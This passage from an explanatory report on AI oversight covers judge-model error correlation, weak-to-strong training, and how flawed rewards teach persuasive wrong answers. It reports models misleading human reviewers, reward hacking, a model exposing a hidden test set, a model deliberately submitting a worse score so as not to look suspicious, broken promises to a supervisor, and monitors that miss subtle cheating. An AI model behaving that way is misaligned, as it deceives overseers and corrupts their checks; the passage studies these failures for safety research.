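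More recent models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each agreed with the reference answer 91% to 93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in 0.64% of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both are wrong in about 5% of cases, so the second judge catches fewer than four in ten of the first one's mistakes. Using models from different companies helped little, because they shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did.

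Some of this agreement may come from faulty reference answers, since good judges will all be marked wrong when the reference is wrong. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and two judges each made independent mistakes on 5% of items, the judges would appear to err together about five times as often as chance predicts. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong reference answers barely changed their estimate for ten weaker judges, but those judges disagreed with the reference on more than a third of items. The same few wrong references would matter much more for judges that are nearly always right.

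Larger panels face the same limit. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The paper estimates that the nine votes were worth about two independent ones.

Many models overlook missing steps. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) tested model judges on worked solutions from which the researchers had deleted a necessary calculation. The judges passed 78% to 99% of these solutions. One of the smallest judges passed 78%, while the largest, with 26 billion parameters, passed 95%. The largest judge noticed invented facts more often than missing steps, but still flagged only 29% of the solutions that contained one. Overlooking missing steps is a serious weakness in a checker, because First Proof's referees found that AI-written proofs often skim over the hardest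 step.

Weaker checkers can make different mistakes from stronger models. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of small open models were nearly unrelated to those of leading models. Yet a majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for a vote of only GPT, Claude and Grok. Different mistakes help only if the weaker checker is often right where the others are wrong, and Xu and colleagues found that people were right where models were wrong on just 8.9% of questions.

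### Training a strong model on weak labels

Another approach is to accept that the overseer will make mistakes and see whether the stronger model can learn the task anyway. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced this test in 2023 and called it weak-to-strong generalisation. It has four steps:

1. Researchers train a weak model on correct answers to a task.
2. The weak model labels new questions and gets some of them wrong.
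3. Researchers train a strong model on those labels.
4. They test the strong model on questions with known answers, and compare it with an identical model that they trained on correct labels.

If the strong model only copied its supervisor, it would end up equally accurate. In practice it often does better. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor).

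Goel and colleagues ran this test with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The weak models had 1 to 3 billion parameters and the strong ones 7 to 9 billion. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The strong model gained 3.3 points over its supervisor out of a possible 7.1, so it recovered about 46% of the gap.

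The standard explanation is that the strong model already has most of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly show it what the task is. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) develops this idea mathematically. Results from Goel and colleagues also support it. On questions that the weak supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right when trained on correct labels, the strong model trained on weak labels was right 72% of the time.

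The student model also learned things from its weaker supervisor that it would otherwise have missed. Where the supervisor was right and the model trained on correct labels was wrong, the student was right 42% of the time. Training helped more on tasks where the student and supervisor made different mistakes. If leading models' errors continue to converge, models may therefore learn less from each other's labels.

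These results are encouraging for training but don't solve the checking problem. The researchers could count the strong model's successes only because they had the correct answers. A supervisor that compared the strong model's answers with its own labels would count every correction of its mistakes as an error.

The test may also be easier than the situation it represents. A strong model has probably learned about ordinary language tasks from text by people who do them much better than a small language model. Its training text contains no such guidance for a research question that nobody has answered, so the supervisor's mistakes may be harder to overcome.

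Researchers in 2024 studied a related idea called easy-to-hard generalisation. They train a model only on easy questions, which people can label correctly, and test whether it also improves on hard ones. The easy questions might come from school mathematics and the hard ones from university mathematics. Suppose a model gets 50% of the hard questions right before training, 62% after training on easy ones and 65% after training on hard ones with correct labels. Training on easy questions has then produced 12 of the 15 percentage points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

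Training on easy questions avoids teaching the model the supervisor's mistakes, but hard questions may require a skill that the easy ones never test. For example, a student can do thousands of textbook exercises without having to decide whether an approximation is justified in a new situation. Checking whether the training worked still requires reliable answers to the hard questions.

### How well a weak model stands in for a person

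To match GPQA's human scores, a researcher might use GPT-4.1, which scored 65.4% in Vals AI's ranking, to represent the experts and GPT-3.5, which scored 30.6%, for the non-experts. But a model and a person with the same score may not be equally good at checking answers. An expert in one branch of physics may know little outside it, whereas a model tends to know something about every subject. The expert can also spend a week on one line of an answer, run an experiment or call a colleague.

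There is some direct evidence that people and models respond differently to debate. Carro and colleagues reported in 2026 that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker AI models did not. The improvement in people was uncertain, so the size of the difference is too. Kenton and colleagues suspect that models judge poorly partly because they are trained mostly to answer questions directly, and that practice in judging debates might help. They also found that their model judges often favoured an answer because of its position, especially in debates.

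These experiments leave out some human weaknesses. People's attention may lapse over a long series of answers, whereas a model can start afresh on each one. People may also defer because they are short of time, find a machine's answer authoritative or don't want to look foolish. In Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairs, the judges also deferred to the critic, but a different prompt or more training might change a model's behaviour in a way that has no counterpart in people.

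Shared training data can bias the results in either direction. In all five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge and the stronger model came from the same developer. Such a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking, and so accept mistakes that a person would catch. But its training data may also have included the test questions or similar ones. It could then recognise the right answer without following the argument, which a person new to the question could not do.

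Researchers could test how well weak models stand in for human checkers by giving both the same worked solutions with known errors. They would need to compare which wrong solutions each group accepts, and whether the share accepted rises similarly in both groups as stronger models write the solutions. Overall accuracy is not enough because people and models could score the same while missing different errors.

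## What mistaken checks do to training

Two checkers with the same error rate can have different effects on a model's training, depending on which wrong answers they accept. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Random mistakes mostly slow the model's progress, but if a checker tends to accept a particular kind of wrong answer, the model learns to give more answers of that kind.

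### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not, and the checker gives the wrong verdict in a share *e* of cases, whatever the answer says. A model that is right in a share *p* of cases then earns, on average,

*p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e* = *e* + *p*(1 − 2*e*).

As long as the share of checks that are wrong, *e*, is below one half, the average reward rises with accuracy. If *e* is 20%, a model that is right half the time gets an average reward of 0.50, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.56. With error-free checks, the gap would be 0.10 instead of 0.06. The number of answers needed to tell the two models apart grows with 1/(1 − 2*e*)², so it is nearly three times as large as with error-free checks when *e* is 20%, and about 25 times as large when *e* is 40%.

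Checkers usually accept wrong answers more often than they reject right ones. If a model's accuracy is *p*, and its checker accepts a fraction *a* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *r* of right ones, the model's average reward is *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*. This rises with accuracy whenever *a* + *r* is less than 1. A checker who accepts 60% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones meets that condition, so leniency alone doesn't make training favor wrong answers.

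The trouble starts when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Compare two policies, or ways of answering, that training could make more common. The plain policy is right 30% of the time, and its wrong answers pass 40% of the time. The persuasive policy is right only 20% of the time, but its wrong answers pass 70% of the time. Right answers from either one pass 95% of the time. Their average rewards are:

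- Plain: 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.565
- Persuasive: 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.75

Training therefore favours the less accurate policy, and collecting more verdicts from the same checker would only make that outcome more certain.

Under this formula, raising the model's accuracy *p* by one percentage point adds 1 − *r* − *a* points to the reward, while making wrong answers one point more likely to pass adds 1 − *p*. A one-point gain in persuasion therefore adds more than a one-point gain in accuracy when *p* is below *a* + *r*, which is 45% for the plain policy. The incentive to persuade is strongest on questions the model usually gets wrong, and a model that is right 90% of the time would gain little from being more persuasive.

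The example assumes that the model can only choose between the two policies. If the model can find the right answer, training will also push it towards giving that answer, because right answers still score higher than persuasive wrong ones (95% against 70%).

A persuasive habit also has to appear before training can reward it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how quickly a behaviour spreads under a common training method that compares several answers to the same prompt. If a share π of answers show the behaviour and their reward is *g* standard deviations higher than that of the other answers, the behaviour's log-odds grow at a rate proportional to *g*π(1 − π). At the same *g*, the log-odds grow about 25 times faster for a behaviour found in half of all answers than for one found in 1% of them.

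Training can also reinforce habits that are not themselves rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments in which traits that tended to accompany high-quality answers became more common during training. For example, if right answers sound more confident than wrong ones, training could make the model sound more confident in general, including when it is wrong.

### A test on people

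*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the first direct test of whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to imitate those ratings, and then train the main model to score well with the reward model. Wen's group tested whether a model that had learned to score well this way would also fool real people.

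The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a solution to a hard coding problem. The solution counted as correct only if it passed every test for that problem, an average of 34 tests.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's ratings of arguments about such passages and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. They based this rule on a pilot study in which people checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts matched people's almost as well as two people's verdicts matched each other.

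Thirty-five freelancers reviewed answers to the reading task, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering reviewed the programs. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The freelancers could consult the passage but had only three minutes. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on inputs of their choice. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

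| Task and training reward | Change in answers approved | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. In the second row, reviewers were then wrong more than half the time. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise there.

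Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the experiment, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible reviewers. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since the students spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds compared with 540) and tried slightly more tests.

Reviewers' comments and the answers themselves suggest that training made wrong arguments more consistent and faulty programs harder to read. Before training, a wrong argument might defend one option and then drift into defending the other. After training, arguments also made better use of invented or selectively quoted evidence. These programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers relied more on running tests. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The version from before training had passed 58.3% of the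 official tests but often failed the reviewer's first test.

When Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, accuracy improved and the false acceptance rate rose much less. This suggests that most of the effect came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### Objections to the experiment

The most serious criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They were trying to build on the experiment when they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found the explanation in the training code. It cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it didn't give the reward model the passage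 at all.

A model in that position can hardly become more accurate, so it can raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, using the reward based on Chatbot Arena votes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna's group attributes the misleading behaviour to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as it had in the original, so something other than the missing text must have contributed to that fall. They also counted a run as gaming the reward only if accuracy fell while the reward rose. Wen's broader test covered any case where people's approval rose out of proportion to correctness, so a model whose accuracy stayed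 at chance could still meet it. Chandna's group didn't repeat the human review, so nobody knows whether their retrained model would mislead people more or less.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from members of Wen's team. They say that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long source for every answer.

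The second argument is reasonable. A reward model without the passage is an extreme case of a checker who can't verify what an answer relies on, like a reader of a physics derivation who can't judge the key approximation. The first argument is weaker, because a developer who wants correct answers would try to give the model the information it needs. As a commenter on the post points out, the original paper also presented its setup as ordinary practice, and others have cited it that way.

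The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in roughly a third of cases and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense programs. Still, Chandna's group would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The students became worse at judging the programs, and the reward resembled the checks that people make in practice.

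The two reading experiments fit the calculation above. Even a crude reward made the model more accurate when it could find the right answer. When it couldn't, training mostly changed its arguments. Research questions that a model can't yet solve are closer to the second case, though no one has run Wen's test on such questions.

### Rewards that a program computes

One way to avoid human error in scoring is to use verifiable rewards, which a program computes, usually by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests. Unlike a human grader's scores, the program's scores aren't affected by fatigue or confident wording.

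A matching answer is weaker evidence that a model solved the question when the answer is easy to guess. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions in a set and guesses on the rest. With four options per question, it is rewarded 55% of the time, and 27% of the rewarded answers are guesses. With yes-or-no questions, that share is 43%. If the answer is a 25-digit number, lucky guesses practically disappear. But answering "I don't know" earns no reward in any of these formats, so training encourages the model to guess.

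A model can reach a correct answer that nobody could guess through incomplete or faulty reasoning. In the FrontierMath problem about a polynomial of degree 19, a model could remember the Chebyshev polynomials, calculate *p*(19) and submit it without any argument that no other polynomial qualifies. It would earn the same reward as a model with a full proof.

Training on many questions weeds out only the methods that usually fail, so a model can keep one that fails occasionally. For instance, it might learn to drop any term that looks small if doing so is safe in nearly all its practice problems. The habit could then produce a wrong answer on a new research question, a case in which a grader that compared only final answers would never have tested it.

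Wrong answer keys are another weakness because a model can attempt the same question many times in training, and a faulty key rewards the same wrong answer each time, even though such errors may look random across a whole set of questions. Training on the exam question whose key gave oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth would teach a model to answer oganesson.

Tests for computer code have similar gaps, because a program can pass the tests and fail on other inputs. A model may also try to exploit the tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation by the organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test set.

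Formal proofs offer a stronger reward. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, every step follows, so a model can't earn the reward with a right answer and a broken argument. But someone other than the model should set the formal statement in advance, or the model could earn its reward by answering an easier question, such as by disproving a version of the Collatz conjecture that includes 0. At least two checkers should also confirm the proof, because a model that makes millions of attempts could come across a bug like the one behind the false Collatz proof of July 2026.

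This kind of reward is also all or nothing, so a proof with a good idea and one missing lemma gets the same reward as nonsense. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 tries and makes 16 attempts in a round of training, there is a 98% chance that all 16 fail and the model learns nothing about that theorem from that round. Developers therefore need a supply of problems that the model can sometimes solve.

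Rewarding only correctness does little to help people judge a model's answers. When Wen's group trained on true correctness in the reading task, the model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and reviewers often chose "unsure".

Much scientific work cannot be scored by a program. A program can compare a predicted boiling point with a measured one, but it has no reference value for judging whether a question was worth asking, whether an experiment ruled out the most likely alternative explanation or whether an approximation was justified. Some claims can be tested, but only slowly. If a training run needed 100,000 scored attempts at designing a drug and a laboratory could test 100 compounds a day, scoring would take nearly three years. Developers who want to train on such work sooner have to rely on a person or another model to judge what looks right, so persuasive wrong answers become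 a problem again.

### Helping the checker during training

When people have to judge answers, models can be trained to help them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. To create examples with known faults, contractors inserted bugs into code written by a model and described them. On mistakes that models had made naturally, raters preferred the critic's criticisms to those written by people in 63% of cases. The critic also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

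How much a critic helps in training depends on which errors it finds. Elasky and colleagues' more recent critics reduced false acceptance by 7 to 10 points in the pairs where they helped. In the earlier example, a critic that cut the pass rate of all wrong answers by 10 points would lower the plain policy's reward to 0.495 and the persuasive policy's to 0.67, so training would still favour the persuasive policy. If the critic helped only with the persuasive answers, it would have to cut their pass rate from 70% to below 47% before the plain, more accurate policy earned more reward. A critic should therefore be trained on the most convincing wrong answers, since catching unconvincing ones changes little.

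Another approach trains the model to write solutions that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using primary-school mathematics problems. They trained three roles in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
2. A "helpful" version of a stronger model learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
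3. A "sneaky" version learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepted, which gave the verifier harder examples for the next round.

As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. Solutions from a model trained only to get the right answer became harder for people to check, but that model was more accurate than the helpful one.

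This result is promising because a small model and human readers needed similar things. It also confirms that the same kind of training can make wrong solutions more convincing when it rewards that. But the problems were easy enough that any of the reviewers could have solved them with more time. A clearly written proof in an unfamiliar field may still depend on a step that its reader can't judge.

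Developers can also use an automated monitor to detect and penalise cheating. This helps only if the monitor catches most kinds of cheating about equally well. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of obvious cheats but only 10% of subtle ones. If an honest success or an uncaught cheat earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average rewards are 0.3 for honesty, 0.1 for the obvious cheat and 0.9 for the subtle one. The penalty would stop the obvious cheating and leave the subtle kind as the best strategy.

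In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) propose letting the model learn from attempts that the monitor flags as cheating, but only in a designated set of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers delete that set after training. The researchers hope that those parameters also absorb cheating that the monitor missed, so that deleting them removes both kinds. In the experiments, this method could prevent cheats that the monitors could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task.

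Hu and colleagues have so far tried the method only on small models with simple monitors. The method also works only if the monitor catches some cheating related to what it misses. If people had never recognised a certain kind of false scientific argument, the method would have no flagged examples to start from.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the examples so far, a model has to come across a flaw in the grader during training before it can be rewarded for exploiting it. A model that works out what its grader rewards could also exploit flaws it never met in training. Højmark's group, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

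Ordinary testing can't identify a model that seeks reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, that model gives the same answers as one that shares the developers' aims. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader prefers something else doesn't work well either, because models can recognise the test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

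Højmark's group therefore used further training to change the model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what the grader and some other authority preferred. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones. Another copy learned the reverse. If both copies tend to use the style they learned the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

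The two conflicting preferences are essential. In an early version with only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured a certain coding style, and adopted it because it concluded that the leadership must want to comply.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified which of these a model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four coding tests. The model it was built from already leaned that way, and the additional training may have been too weak to overcome this.

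They then examined four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership and the law. Preferences changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two authorities, which makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

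A further experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. This is how often each version broke its promise:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

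The late version had broken its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded dishonesty didn't make it more dishonest. The change came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an example, the model wrote in its reasoning, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor," and then broke the promise. A test about falsifying reports showed a similar gap between the early and late versions.

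Learning to cheat may also make a model more sensitive to its grader in general. With this method, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

A model's written reasoning won't always reveal this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also cite a case where a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted something worse, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Anyone judging the model by its results would find a plausible imperfect answer harder to question than a perfect one.

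The results may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a LessWrong user called vigji repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. This suggests that training on verifiable rewards need not produce reward-seeking. It doesn't refute the original result, because it was one person's course project and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in amount or kind.

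One explanation for such differences is how varied the training is. A trick that works in only one kind of task earns rewards only when that task comes up, but working out what the grader rewards can help in every task. With 1,000 equally common tasks, the general strategy could earn rewards 1,000 times as often as any single trick. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this idea, in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very unlikely at the start. If real training works the same way, adding more kinds of question to stop an AI model from relying on narrow tricks could lead it to study the grader instead.

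Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, turns such arguments into measurable quantities. Its framework describes which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it successfully in different training setups.

It is unclear how often this happens in released models. The o3 versions had no safety training, and Højmark's tests measured behaviour, which can't show whether a model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. Inoculation prompting may help. With this technique, developers tell the model during training that a certain shortcut is allowed,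 so that taking it doesn't teach the model to go against their wishes.

The experiments also used coding style, promises and reports, where anyone can see which side the model took. For a scientific answer, the equivalent question is whether the model gives the answer it considers most likely to be true or the one it expects the checker to accept. Researchers could test this by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs about which of two rival theories its grader favours, then comparing their answers to questions that experts have settled.

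## Whether people can judge safety research done by AI

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some researchers want AI systems to do most of this work, including research on making their more capable successors safe, while people decide which results to trust. A model that has learned to please its grader would be poorly suited to this work, but people could also accept bad research from a model that was trying to help.

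### The case for delegating the research

Jan Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, set out the argument when he was working on alignment at OpenAI. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People may be unable to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, but they only need to build an AI system that can make more progress on it than they can.
2. Language models will become capable enough for this, since much of the work consists of reading and writing text.
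3. The system needs to be only well-behaved enough for this narrow job, because people will discard any work they can't rigorously evaluate.
4. Evaluating alignment research is easier than producing it, so people can achieve more by judging the system's work than by doing their own.
5. People's judgments, made with AI help, can also train better research systems, and the most urgent task for each system is to make its successor more aligned.

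Leike's argument depends mostly on the claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He supports this with logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, where checking a solution is quick, and with everyday cases. For example, sports fans can tell who is winning, and people can compare smartphones they could never build. He also gives a counterexample, nutritional supplements, which are often of poor quality because buyers would need laboratory equipment to test them.

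His closest comparison is with NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time.

If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on 62.5% of them, so 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement means each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted. The reviews clearly contain information, as Leike says, but two committees can also agree because they both missed the same error.

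The comparison also covers only effort, but the plan depends on how often reviewers make mistakes. Reviewers for the *BMJ* spent far less time on each paper than its authors had, but they missed about two-thirds of the major errors planted in it. Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 research proposals and only one would work. Reviewers who always recognise the good one but wrongly accept 1% of the others would approve about 101 proposals, and about 100 of those would fail.

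Leike acknowledges that his examples do not prove that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. He warns that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would miss it. He also leaves open how much easier evaluation is without feedback from the real world. For example, if code might be dangerous to run, rewriting it could be easier than finding its flaws.

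### Flaws that a reviewer doesn't know to look for

A commenter on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, objected that rewarding research for looking promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. Someone replied that it was very unclear how big a problem this would be. The experiments on people described earlier show that this can happen, at least when a model can't easily find the right answer.

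In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a broader objection that applies even if nobody is trying to fool anyone. He thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that affect his life and would have been worth paying to fix. Because buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws. He expects people who delegate alignment research to have the same trouble, since they don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to. He thinks delegating most of the work could succeed, but doesn't expect it to.

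Wentworth presents this as his main disagreement with Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate. A commenter on the post replies that Wentworth has changed the question, and that people gain a great deal by relying on work they can only partly check. A keyboard may have flaws its buyer will never notice, but the buyer would do much worse trying to build one.

This is a good defence of delegation in general, but it works less well for safety research. A keyboard can still type despite a hidden flaw, whereas a hidden flaw in the case for releasing a powerful model could defeat the purpose of making that case. The relevant comparison is also different, because a developer can choose not to release the model if people can't produce a sound safety case either.

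Leike's rule of discarding whatever people can't evaluate offers some protection. If a program relies on a number being prime and the model can't show that it is, the reviewer rejects the program, even if the model is right. The rule reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Leike thinks developers could manage without the correct work they discard.

But the rule applies only when reviewers realise that they can't evaluate something. Another commenter on Wentworth's post expects that a good reviewer will rarely feel sure while overlooking a problem. The evidence from students and journal reviewers suggests that this mistake is common, though neither group was checking alignment research.

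Leike also argues that if people can't evaluate alignment research, even a human researcher who found a solution would be unable to convince others. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people who read a colleague's work usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. A company's code review might catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs that an employee had deliberately hidden. Such a review may be enough if the company has good reason to trust the employee, but the company may have much less reason to trust an AI system.

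### Which research experiments can check

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds by how people can evaluate it. In the first, they can check whether a number improved, such as how accurately a model predicts text. In the second, which he calls normal science, they also have to interpret results, but they can test an interpretation with further experiments or check the mathematics. In the third, conceptual research, which includes philosophy and much forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue because they can't find out the answer in time.

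Alignment research includes all three. Training a model to flatter users less can produce a measurable improvement. Studying whether a model pretends to share its developers' aims is experimental and relatively fast, because researchers can repeat an experiment within hours and look at the model's internal workings. Working out how a future system might become dangerous, or whether the evidence shows that it is safe, is largely conceptual.

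Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about having AI do the experimental part, since people have a good record of evaluating such work in other sciences. He is much less confident about conceptual research, where experts still disagree. He thinks people would at first need to evaluate research only at the level of the best human experts, which is a lower bar than some critics set. They could then use large amounts of automated experimental work to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

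For example, researchers could train a model without recent results in string theory, a highly mathematical branch of physics, and then see whether physicists from other fields arrive at those results with the model's help. They could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and test which kinds of AI assistance help people find them.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay objects that normal science depends on conceptual work more than he allows. The commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found very different numbers. Researchers have to work out what each experiment measured before they can draw conclusions from the data. This makes the distinction between conceptual and empirical research less sharp, but a biologist who misinterprets a measurement can usually run another experiment. In the same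 discussion, Carlsmith accepts that AI capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research.

### A method that raises a measured score

Reviewers have very different things to check at the two ends of Carlsmith's range. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied the easier end in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. One was deception, which they defined as a model saying, under pressure, something it privately knows to be false.

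For each behaviour, five agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. A separate evaluator scored every trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to larger models too.

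The researchers compared these methods with 30 ideas from 28 people who had published on the behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours the people addressed. However, the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents.

A reviewer could check much of this work without understanding why a method works. They could first repeat the training and measure the score again. The AI score used in the comparison with people was the best of roughly 150, so luck is a serious concern. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. A fresh measurement removes that error. The agents also had to describe each method before seeing its result, so a reviewer can compare the original plan with what the agents did.

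Next, the reviewer could look for side effects. Chen and colleagues' test of general abilities rejected a method only if the drop in score was too large to be chance, and it had so few questions that a drop of around ten points could pass. The selected methods lowered instruction-following scores for all ten behaviours, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including deception. None of these drops led to rejection, but their consistent direction suggests that the methods do impair instruction following. A reviewer could settle this with a larger test.

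It is harder to tell whether a better score means a more honest model. Chen and colleagues used an AI auditor to invent new scenarios, and they found improvements on almost every behaviour. This is useful evidence, but the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran the conversations and judged them, so any blind spot would affect both. They also did not test whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks. A reviewer could test that too, but it would be more expensive.

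In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on the automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. That is a striking result for about 60 hours of work, but the comparison depends heavily on the audit. The two scores don't show how the models would compare on problems the audit doesn't cover.

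### An argument that a future model will not deceive

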